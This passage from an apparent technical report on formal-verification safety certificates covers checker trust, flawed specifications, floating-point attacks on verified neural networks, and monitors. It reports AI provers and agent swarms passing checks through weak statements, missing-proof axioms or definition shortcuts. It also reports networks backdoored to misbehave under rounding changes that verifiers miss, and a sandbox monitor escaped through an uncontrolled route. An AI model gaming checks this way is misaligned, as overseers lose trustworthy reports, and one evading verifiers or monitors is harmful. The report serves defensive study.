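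4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3 bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same source code, so they should produce identical output even though their own machine code may differ. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's rules, it will insert them in step 3 and the results will differ. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research.

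The method assumes that the second compiler does not contain the same attack and translates this source code correctly, though it may have other bugs. The compilers must always produce the same output from the same input. The recipient must also trust the computer and the program that compares the files. Even then, a match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code for openly written attacks.

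CakeML offers a different defence. HOL4 produced cake_lpr's machine code by running the CakeML compiler inside the logic, and the correctness theorem is about that machine code, so a corrupted C compiler could not have changed it. An attacker could still target the software that runs HOL4, but would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about the altered code.

### Does the regress make checked proofs worthless?

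DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that no amount of software can settle whether a proof is correct. They were responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of which came with machine-checked Lean proofs. To accept one of these proofs, a mathematician has to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. Any tool that checks those layers needs checking too. They write that unless people can trace and verify every link in this chain, the proof is only "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script".

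They are right that the regress has no end. They also quote the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". No software can do that, and the bugs of 2026 contradict the claim. But an endless regress doesn't make a checked proof worthless. If it did, safety tests and human review would be worthless too. Safety tests also depend on compilers, operating systems and processors, and they leave most cases untried. Human referees make mistakes and rely on earlier papers that they have not checked.

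DeMillo and Lipton also list too many things to trust. They include the language model's reasoning, but a recipient doesn't have to trust the model that found a proof if a sound kernel has checked the proof. They mention that OpenAI withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors, but don't say whether any of these had Lean proofs.

They also claim that independent checkers such as nanoda failed because of shared blind spots. Their example is the Collatz case, but Lean and nanoda had different bugs there. The faulty test for telling proofs from data would have been a better example of a shared blind spot, but nanoda withstood the other attacks that Daniel Selsam reported.

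Their most serious warning is that if a false lemma gets into a shared library, anyone can use it to prove anything, and nobody will read millions of machine-written proofs to find it. Whenever someone repairs the kernel, developers can recheck the whole library, which takes well under an hour of computing time for Mathlib. Rechecking removes lemmas that depended on a known bug, but lemmas that depend on an unreported bug remain.

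The best reply to the regress argument is that the trusted parts are fixed, shared by many users and open to public attack. A flaw in Lean's kernel matters to everyone who uses Lean, so people have good reason to look for one, and a single repair helps them all. By contrast, a flaw in one company's private safety argument may interest nobody outside that company.

An LRAT checker can stay fixed for years, but Lean's developers changed their kernel repeatedly in the summer of 2026. Sharing a checker also carries a risk, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against every recipient who relies on that checker.

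Public attempts to break a checker help only if the people who find flaws report them. OpenAI reported the bugs that its models found in Lean. But an AI developer required to submit safety proofs may also have the best models for finding the next bug, and it would have a reason to keep that bug secret.

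## Does the proved statement mean what the reader thinks?

Even with a sound checker, a developer can get a false assurance accepted if the recipient misunderstands the theorem. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement can be much weaker than the recipient believes. Honest developers also mistake a weak statement for a stronger one, often without noticing.

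### How a valid proof can establish the wrong claim

Here is a safety claim about a vehicle that steers itself:

- Assumption: A position reading arrives in every 10-millisecond interval, and any two readings are at least 20 milliseconds apart.
- Conclusion: The vehicle never leaves its lane.

No stream of readings can satisfy both halves of the assumption, which two engineers could easily have written separately. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the claim has a short, valid proof that doesn't refer to the steering. It also follows from the same assumption that the vehicle leaves its lane at every bend. Logicians call such claims vacuously true. Comparator would accept the proof if the regulator's own file contained this assumption.

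Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a real case in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so its formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 counted as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions were therefore impossible to meet, and a prover could prove the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

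A definition can also make a claim trivial. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes Lean proofs about large numbers of interacting particles, which an AI system wrote under Miller's direction. The project's definition of a "weak solution" required an equation to hold for every smooth test function that is zero outside a bounded region. The Lean code used the symbol ⊤ for "smooth", but in Mathlib the symbol's meaning had changed to "real-analytic". A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so the only remaining test function was zero itself. The equation became 0 = 0, and everything counted as a weak solution.

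Lean accepted the code throughout, and the list of axioms could not reveal the problem. Miller reports that a thirty-second check of the definition revealed it, and that the correction affected twelve places.

Familiar arithmetic can mislead a reader in the same way. Suppose a specification requires that the gap to the next car minus the braking distance be at least 0. If both are natural numbers in Lean, subtraction returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative. With a gap of 5 metres and a braking distance of 20, Lean computes 5 − 20 = 0, so the condition holds even though the car cannot stop in time.

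Sometimes the formal statement is missing a condition. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was weaker than Erdős intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

It can be hard to tell whether a missing condition matters. One paper gives the example of a linear algebra exercise whose formal version leaves out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. The paper calls this condition essential, but the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions if we accept the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The formal statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it would also solve the exercise.

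Finally, the producer can assume a difficult step instead of proving it. Lean's list of axioms includes the step if it is declared as an axiom, but not if it is one of the theorem's own assumptions. For example, Miller's theorem about the limit of many particles assumes a stability estimate. This is legitimate because the project proves the estimate separately, but a recipient who looked only at the axiom list could not tell whether anyone had proved it.

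### How often does this happen?

The best evidence comes from benchmarks for AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor is not zero, but 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect.

These numbers do not give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems. One dataset, ProverBench, also dominates the certified defects, since its 199 findings about axioms probably make up half of the 398. The checks could not detect a statement that is provable and sensible but different from the original problem.

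A smaller collection had a much higher proportion of defects. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) cites a report of problems in 13 of the 26 Lean tasks in ScienceBoard, a benchmark for AI agents. Nine required proofs of false statements, one had contradictory assumptions, one formalised the wrong condition, and two accepted answers that could not run as programs, although the tasks were meant to test programs.

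False statements are a nuisance in a benchmark because no prover can legitimately solve them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems that two provers had failed to solve, after which one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. A false specification is fairly harmless to someone who receives a safety certificate, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Statements that are too weak are dangerous, and they make provers look better than they are. When researchers repaired weakened statements in the ProofNet benchmark, the provers' success rates fell.

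Provers can also leave steps unproved. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 659 problems of PutnamBench. "Sampling" means generating complete proofs independently, and "search" means using earlier results to decide what to try next.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with a compiled proof | Still solved after the audit |
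|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

In the last row, 19 of the 44 proofs depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof. They had passed a search for the word "sorry" because of the `apply?` bug. Excluding them cut DeepSeek's total from 44 to 25 and put it behind another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which solved 36 problems with 128 attempts. Vamshi and Yang found no `sorryAx` proofs from Goedel or a third prover, so the figure of 19 in 44 applies to one model on one benchmark.

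An axiom list would not have caught the other widely cited example. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026, cited in Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026) reports that agents in a large cooperating group got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Such a shortcut changes what the theorem means, and the proof of the changed theorem can be valid.

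### What human reviewers found in OpenAI's proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that an internal model had proved and then formalised in Lean. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined what reviewers had checked in 18 assessments of individual chapters. They took part in the review project that produced these assessments, but did not recheck all ten proofs themselves.

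No confirmed error remains in a main result, but one reviewer of chapter 8 found some steps too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision. Only some of the assessments covered whether the Lean statements matched the published theorems, so a favourable review is not always evidence that they match.

A reviewer found an error in chapter 6 of OpenAI's manuscript that existed only in the reviewers' copy. The original formula gave the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a letter. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of success and correctly objected to the formula as it appeared in the copy. Someone reviewing a specification should likewise read the file that the checker reads, because a copy in a report may differ from it.

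Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the proposition proved in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement the developer advertises. One of OpenAI's results disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes with an infinite family of counterexamples. Another researcher independently found a pair of counterexamples, which supports the headline that the conjecture is false but not OpenAI's stronger theorem. A safety certificate could be misread in the same way if the press release claims more than the safety report, and the report claims more than the theorem.

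### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library whose developers use formal verification. It includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In February 2026, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, by the cryptographic software auditor Symbolic Software, described three errors in the library's specifications and proofs. CE Labs is Symbolic Software's name for the library's developers.

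The first error concerns rounding. To expand a compressed *d*-bit number *x*, the ML-KEM standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification in libcrux added 1,664, which is the right number for compression. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0.

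The second error was a missing conversion between two representations of a polynomial. The third was a lemma that every 12-bit number fits in a single bit, apparently copied from the code for 1-bit numbers.

Symbolic Software slightly overstates the first error by claiming the specification is wrong for every input, since both formulas give 0 when *d* = 11 and *x* = 0. The code that users run does the rounding and conversion correctly, so the first two errors did not make the encryption wrong.

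The errors survived because F*, the language of these proofs, lets developers "admit" a module, which makes the tool accept the module's claims without checking them. The build system admitted the affected modules by default. Symbolic Software found no automated process that switched on the full check for the module with the false lemma, yet the project's status file listed that module as fully verified.

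CE Labs replied to an earlier Symbolic Software report about vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries. In the passages Symbolic Software quotes, CE Labs wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It placed one vulnerability in an unverified wrapper and another in a fallback for a processor-specific operation, and it invited reports of bugs that verification should have caught. The reply came before Symbolic Software published the three errors, so it does not address them.

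CE Labs' distinction between verified and unverified code is reasonable, and its statement may still be literally true, because the new errors are in specifications and proofs. But calling code verified is misleading if the tool never checked the proof. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong specification. In the rounding case, however, the code and the specification disagree, so no valid proof could show that they match. Trying to finish the proof would have exposed the error.

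### How can a recipient review a specification?

The safest starting point is for the recipient, or someone they trust, to write the statement. Rute recommended this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion about claimed proofs of famous conjectures. He argued for standard challenge files but warned that the statement in such a file could be wrong. The recipient therefore has to review even a statement they wrote themselves.

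To check what a theorem means, the reader looks up each term it uses, then each term in those definitions, until only well-tested library definitions remain. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. They also suggest repeating a random sample of these checks to estimate how often reviewers, human or AI, make mistakes.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching off a Lean feature that treats an undeclared name as a new variable. With the feature on, a misspelt name can silently turn a condition about one object into a condition about something unrelated.

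The recipient of a proof should list its axioms and assumptions. Lean can list the axioms automatically, but the recipient has to read the theorem's assumptions. For each assumption, the recipient should ask whether somebody has proved it, measured it or only hoped it was true.

**One example is enough to prove that the assumptions can be met.** If the engineers correct the vehicle's specification so that readings only have to be at least 5 milliseconds apart, readings every 8 milliseconds satisfy both halves of the assumption, because every 10-millisecond interval contains at least one. The example should also resemble real use, because a parked vehicle may satisfy all the assumptions even if no moving vehicle can.

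One way to check a definition is to prove the consequences it should have. If the definition of "leaving the lane" is right, it should be easy to prove that a vehicle in the next lane has left its own and that a vehicle in the middle of its lane has not. In libcrux, a test that expanding 0 gives 0 would have exposed the rounding error for most values of *d*. In Miller's project, someone could have tried to prove that a nonzero test function exists.

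It also helps to test the specification on a system that should fail it. If the producer's theorem can still be proved for a steering controller that always turns left, the specification is too weak. The specification that required only *a* common divisor from Euclid's program would fail this test.

To check a definition, two people can formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove the versions equivalent. A failed attempt often reveals a case that one of them overlooked. Even if the proof succeeds, both may have made the same mistake.

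AI models can help with the reading, but their reports need checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. The model found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its error reports were correct. Newer models may do better. A recipient who distrusts the developer would also have to consider whether the developer's own model might overlook a gap that favours the developer.

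A review can become outdated too. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares each result in a paper with its Lean counterpart. It records whether the counterpart is missing, planned, stated without a proof, a partial match or fully formalised. When the code changes, LeanTrail rechecks the proofs but keeps its judgements about meaning if the paper's statement and its Lean counterparts are unchanged. Miller's error shows why this is risky, since a library update can change a definition's meaning without changing its text.

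### Why "causes no harm" is harder to specify

A reviewer of a mathematical theorem or a data format usually has something to compare it with. The ML-KEM standard determines what the rounding formula should give, so anyone can show that 832 is wrong. Mathematicians have studied famous conjectures long enough to know many of their consequences. But in the discussion Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow thought an unfamiliar lemma from a new paper was much harder to deal with, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches it.

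There is no agreed baseline for judging whether "the system causes no harm". Suppose a hospital's specification requires that no patient is worse off after the AI system's advice than before. The system would violate this requirement by recommending an operation that saves a patient's life but leaves them in pain for a week. It would meet the requirement if it failed to mention a tumour, because the patient would be no worse off than before the advice.

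The hospital could instead compare each patient with what would have happened without the system. It would have to decide whether "without the system" means advice from a good doctor or no advice at all, how many years to look ahead, and how to weigh a small risk of death against certain pain. Proving expected consequences helps only when people agree on what to expect, and here they may disagree even in simple cases.

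A capable system is also more likely than an ordinary program to find gaps in a specification. Aristotle found a proof that exploited the gap between Erdős's problem and its formal version, although it had only been asked for a proof. If a developer trains a system to avoid whatever a specification defines as harmful, the training may similarly favour harmful behaviour that the specification omits.

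Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows much narrower specifications, such as the one for screening DNA orders. Biologists can test that specification on known sequences and argue about difficult cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also want regulators and outside observers to be able to dispute it.

Both measures make mistakes easier to find, but neither produces a general definition of harm. A narrow specification covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and public debate may end without agreement. The DNA-screening certificate could be valid and useful even if the same company's chatbot taught people how to make a toxin without ordering any DNA.

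## Does the certificate describe the system that is running?

A proof is about a mathematical object. For a neural network, the object is a list of weights and a formula for combining them with an input. The recipient relies on a machine set up to compute this formula, and the certificate is useful only if the machine behaves like the mathematical object.

Suppose that a certificate covers a network that steers a vehicle. The real vehicle can differ from the one in the proof in at least six ways:

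| Part | What the proof describes | What may be running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network the producer verified | A later version, or a compressed one |
| Number format | Real numbers | Numbers rounded to 32, 16 or 8 bits |
| Order of arithmetic | One formula | Whatever order the hardware and libraries choose |
| Runtime | Memory and library functions that always work | A runtime with a bug |
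| Surrounding software | Inputs in the right units and range | Code that scales the camera image differently |
| Environment | A model of the vehicle and the road | Ice |

### Why the order of arithmetic matters

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. In double precision, the 64-bit version, a number has 53 significant binary digits. Between 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) and 2⁵⁴, this leaves room only for even whole numbers. The computer therefore can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶, with this result:

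- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both are 1.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, often in an order that nobody has specified. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the order varies because processors divide a sum among parallel units, compilers choose an algorithm to suit the workload, and some software merges neighbouring layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order.

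Rounding can also break a property without any change of order. The activation function SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. That version returns 0.9375 for *x* = 15 and about 0.9374999 for a slightly larger *x*.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

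Most of the research concerns robustness. A network's answer is robust if it stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger, and a verifier still reported them as robust. Their attack relied on numerical errors inside the verifier, so a verifier that accounted for those errors could resist it.

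*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack that more careful calculation does not stop. The attack adds a few units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These units compute a sum much like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the additions. If the result differs from the expected one, the network misclassifies almost everything.

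One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of the arithmetic operations. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a common machine learning library, the network classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

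Szász and colleagues then gave their networks to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

| What triggers the bad behaviour | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | None |
| Order of additions, easy version | All eight |
| Order of additions, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono |
| Order of additions, hardest version | None |

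Szász and colleagues consider the four successes on the harder version lucky, because none of these methods is guaranteed to cover every order. The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers' failure on it shows only that they lack a guarantee. The precision attack, however, worked in practice.

They do not offer a verifier that resists these attacks. They suggest making the deployed system always perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision, and having the verifier follow that order exactly. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

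In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters when nobody is trying to exploit it, using a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact numbers. The certifier computes an upper bound *L* on how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the input changes. If *L* is 5, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the certifier approves any input where the lead is larger than 1.5.

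Murray found counterexamples on three ordinary image classifiers at distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images found none at the distances people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3.

Murray then changed the weights so that large numbers cancelled out inside each network. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the change made no relevant difference in the real-number arithmetic that the certifier assumes. But the certifier now issued false certificates for at least 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images on the three networks. On the worst network, these made up 7.9% of all certificates.

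Rounding errors are therefore unlikely to matter much when the producer is honest, at least for networks like these. But the producer chooses the weights, and a certificate is supposed to work even if the recipient distrusts the producer.

### Proofs about the rounded calculation

One remedy is to prove the property for the rounded calculation. When a computer adds *n* numbers in any order, the total rounding error is at most about (*n* − 1) × *u* × *S*, where *S* is the sum of the numbers' absolute values and *u* is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶, the bound is 2 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁶, or about 4.4. The true sum is 1, so any computed result must lie between about −3.4 and 5.4, which includes both 0 and 1.

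Murray extends this kind of analysis to whole networks and to every input within the stated distance. The winning class must now lead by enough to cover both the change in the input and the worst possible rounding. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates from the earlier experiments.

It also rejects some inputs that are robust. On five of six networks, the share of certified test inputs fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, which classifies small photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the rounding in a more precise run before deployment raised this to 33.0%.

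The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, although large models often run on hardware that uses 16 or even 8 bits. It also does not cover merged operations or special-purpose hardware. The choice of library matters too, and Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow because its 32-bit version replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory does not allow for. Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

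Another approach is to give the network's actual program code to a general software verifier, which already models floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples, incorrect verdicts on 3% and no verdict on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

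Whole-number arithmetic avoids much of the problem, because the order of additions doesn't matter as long as every result fits in the bits allotted to it. Developers already convert many networks to 8-bit whole numbers to make them faster. But the conversion changes the network, so the proof has to be about the converted version and needs different methods from those for real numbers.

### Where verified software has failed

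Verified programs without neural networks have also failed, mostly in the code around the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes that store data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs that users see a consistent picture. The researchers found 16 bugs:

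- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in the specifications.

For example, the proof of Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the program sent updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The proof therefore did not apply to the program as it ran. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

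Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for them. The faulty parts usually had only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. A recipient with limited time should therefore test the connections between proved and unproved code first. The researchers built testing tools for this purpose, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

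A test of lean-zip in 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote this file compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the library, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for faults. Anthropic's Claude did the fuzzing on a copy without the theorems, so that it would not assume the code was free of bugs.

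In 105.8 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the proved code. It did find a way to crash the unproved part that reads archive files. A tiny file could be labeled as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program would try to reserve memory for all of it.

Claude also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, and the program could write far more data than would fit. A repair was pending when the post appeared. (A different fault in the same runtime could make Lean's proof checker accept a false proof.)

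The clean fuzzing result for the proved code is impressive, but it is partly due to Lean, which prevents most memory faults in unproved programs too. Fuzzing is also better at finding crashes than wrong answers. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file produced some other way.

Both sides of the dispute over the libcrux cryptographic library agree that unproved code is a weak point. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, reports that bugs have repeatedly appeared in interface code while large verified components had none.

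Researchers disagree about how well the verified parts match the code that runs. The proofs are about a translation of the Rust source code into F*, and Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, argues that this translation can distort the program's meaning. If it does, the original program could contain a fault that a correct proof about the translation doesn't reveal.

A proof about a neural network alone does not cover the software around it, such as the code that crops and scales its inputs, or hardware such as a camera. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites a 6% difference in accuracy for an image recognition system when the comparison included the camera and the image processing.

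### Tying the certificate to the running system

A recipient first has to establish which network the certificate is about. The certificate can include a fingerprint of the network's weights, computed with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

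A dishonest producer could put the fingerprint of one network in a certificate with a proof about another, so the recipient has to do more than compare the fingerprint with that of the weights file. The checker has to build the statement to be proved from the weights file itself, as the recipient does in Necula and Lee's protocol. Marabou's certificates don't allow this yet, because they start from a simplified version of the query.

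A hash also identifies only a file. If the network runs on the developer's servers, the recipient can't see which file is in use. Attestation addresses this by having a protected part of the processor compute a hash of the software as it loads and sign the hash with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with a public key from the processor's manufacturer and compares the hash with the expected one.

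The recipient then has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the key. Attestation also shows only what software the machine loaded, not whether that software works correctly. A server running lean-zip with the faulty runtime would have passed attestation, and an attacker who used the buffer overflow after the check could have changed the program in memory.

The hash must also cover everything that affects the result. In the experiment by Szász and colleagues, changing the batch size alone made a working network useless. A server may keep adjusting the batch size to demand, so an attestation made at startup would not cover later changes.

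*TAO* (2025) proposes a way to check a network's outputs without special hardware. It accepts small differences between the results from different machines, with separate limits for each type of operation. If someone disputes a result, a procedure narrows the disagreement to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Under this method, a safety certificate would have to hold for every result within those limits, because any of them could count as correct.

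### What happens after an update

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further, changes its weights, so the old certificate no longer applies. For example, the earlier certificate proves that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) stays below 1.5 for *x* between −1 and 1. If fine-tuning changes the function to 1.1 × ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), that certificate does not cover the new function.

The property still holds, because the output is now at most 1.1. But the old proof fails for positive *x*. Its three constraints are now *f* − 1.1*x* = 0, *x* ≤ 1 and −*f* ≤ −1.5. With the old multipliers, all equal to 1, they sum to −0.1*x* ≤ −0.5. The *x* no longer cancels, so the checker rejects the proof. If the producer changes the second multiplier to 1.1, the sum is 0 ≤ −0.4, which is the contradiction the proof needs. The case for negative *x* is unchanged. If fine-tuning had increased the weight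 to 1.6 instead, the output would reach 1.6 and no valid proof would exist.

Repairing a proof is not always this easy, and a large network may need a completely new search. An alternative is to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. In the example, the original output never exceeds 1. If the producer had certified that stronger bound, a proof that the two outputs differ by at most 0.3 would be enough to show that the new output stays below 1.5. Murray mentions methods that bound the difference between a network and a compressed version of it, though they assume that both networks compute with real numbers.

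The certificate may also no longer describe the running system after an update to other software. An operator who learns of a buffer overflow in the runtime should install the fix immediately, since waiting for a new proof leaves a known fault open to attackers, but the certificate may cover only the old version. Recipients and producers should therefore agree in advance on which fixes the operator may install before a new proof is ready, and how long the system may then run without one.

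### When the world model is wrong

Hashes, attestation and proofs that account for rounding all help to make the machine match the object in the proof. None of them can correct a mistaken assumption about the machine's surroundings, such as how slippery a road is.

The barrier function for the self-steering vehicle relied on each step halving the distance from the centre of the lane. Suppose that on ice each step increases the distance by 10% instead. A vehicle that starts 0.9 metres from the centre is then 1.59 metres away after six steps, beyond the safe limit of 1.5. This can happen even if the weights match the certificate, the processor has attested the right software, and every calculation is exact.

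Kang and Kim explain that the link between a model and the real system is a definition within the proof, so no derivation can show that it is wrong. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the model with the real system.

A runtime monitor can make part of this comparison while the system runs. After the first step on ice, the model predicts a distance of 0.45 metres, but the sensors measure 0.99. The monitor can then switch to a fallback, such as braking, while the vehicle is still in the safe region. The fallback must also be safe under the new conditions, and hard braking may not be safe on ice.

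Errors in probabilities take longer to notice. In the random version of the example, the distance doubled with probability 1/3 at each step and otherwise halved, and the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state was at most 0.1%. If the true probability of doubling is 0.4, the risk rises to about 1.7%. Over 200 steps, the model predicts about 67 doublings, give or take 7, while the real system would produce about 80. Monitoring all 200 steps would therefore provide only moderate evidence that the model is wrong.

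Some monitors test assumptions and also block forbidden actions, as a sandbox does for an AI agent. Kang and Kim point out that such a monitor can block only what passes through it. The developer no longer has to prove that the agent is safe, but must show that every way out passes through the monitor. The package registry in the July breach was a way out that the monitor did not control.

Other assumptions are impossible to monitor in time to prevent harm. If the world model behind a DNA-screening certificate wrongly classes a dangerous sequence as harmless, the system will approve the order, and nothing it can measure at that moment will look unusual. People might discover the mistake only after someone has made the toxin.

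## Can a proof be checked without revealing the system?

A recipient needs a network's weights to confirm that a certificate is about that network, and many developers would refuse to share them. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient records. Publishing the weights could expose information about the patients and would help attackers find inputs that the model gets wrong. A company also has commercial reasons to keep its weights from a rival, and a state may not want another state to learn what its systems can do.

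Certificates for ordinary software raise the same problem, because the recipient in Necula and Lee's protocol gets the whole program. The proof can also be sensitive, because the clauses in a SAT proof about a program are intermediate conclusions about what the program can do. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues point out in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022) that a company selling program analysis may want to hide these clauses even when the program is public.

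### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof lets a producer convince a recipient that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the producer has a certificate that a public checker would accept. Such a proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the producer has the certificate and both sides follow the protocol, the recipient accepts.
- Soundness: if no such certificate exists, a cheating producer has only a negligible chance of success.
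- Zero knowledge: the recipient learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

The producer first commits to the secret data, such as the weights and the certificate. This commitment hides the data from the recipient and prevents the producer from changing it later.

Luo and colleagues use a type of commitment that is easy to show with small numbers. Suppose the producer's secret number is 2. A preliminary protocol gives the recipient two random numbers, say 7 and 5, and gives the producer the tag 7 × 2 + 5 = 19. Neither side sees the other's numbers. If the producer later claims that the secret was 3, it needs the tag 7 × 3 + 5 = 26, which it can't work out without knowing the 7. The real protocol chooses from 2¹²⁸ numbers, so the producer has almost no chance of guessing the right tag.

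The tags also let the recipient compare secrets without seeing them. The recipient uses the same multiplier, 7, for every secret but a different added number. If two secrets are equal, their tags differ by the same amount as the two added numbers, which the recipient already knows. The producer can prove that the secrets are equal by sending only the difference between the tags. Sums work in a similar way, and products need a longer procedure.

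### Checking a SAT proof without seeing it

Luo and colleagues' protocol, ZKUNSAT, proves that a public formula has no solution while hiding the proof. The formula from the LRAT example had four clauses: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *z*" and "not *x* or not *z*". The first two give "*x*", the last two give "not *x*", and these results together give the empty clause. Each step combines two clauses and removes a variable that one contains and the other negates.

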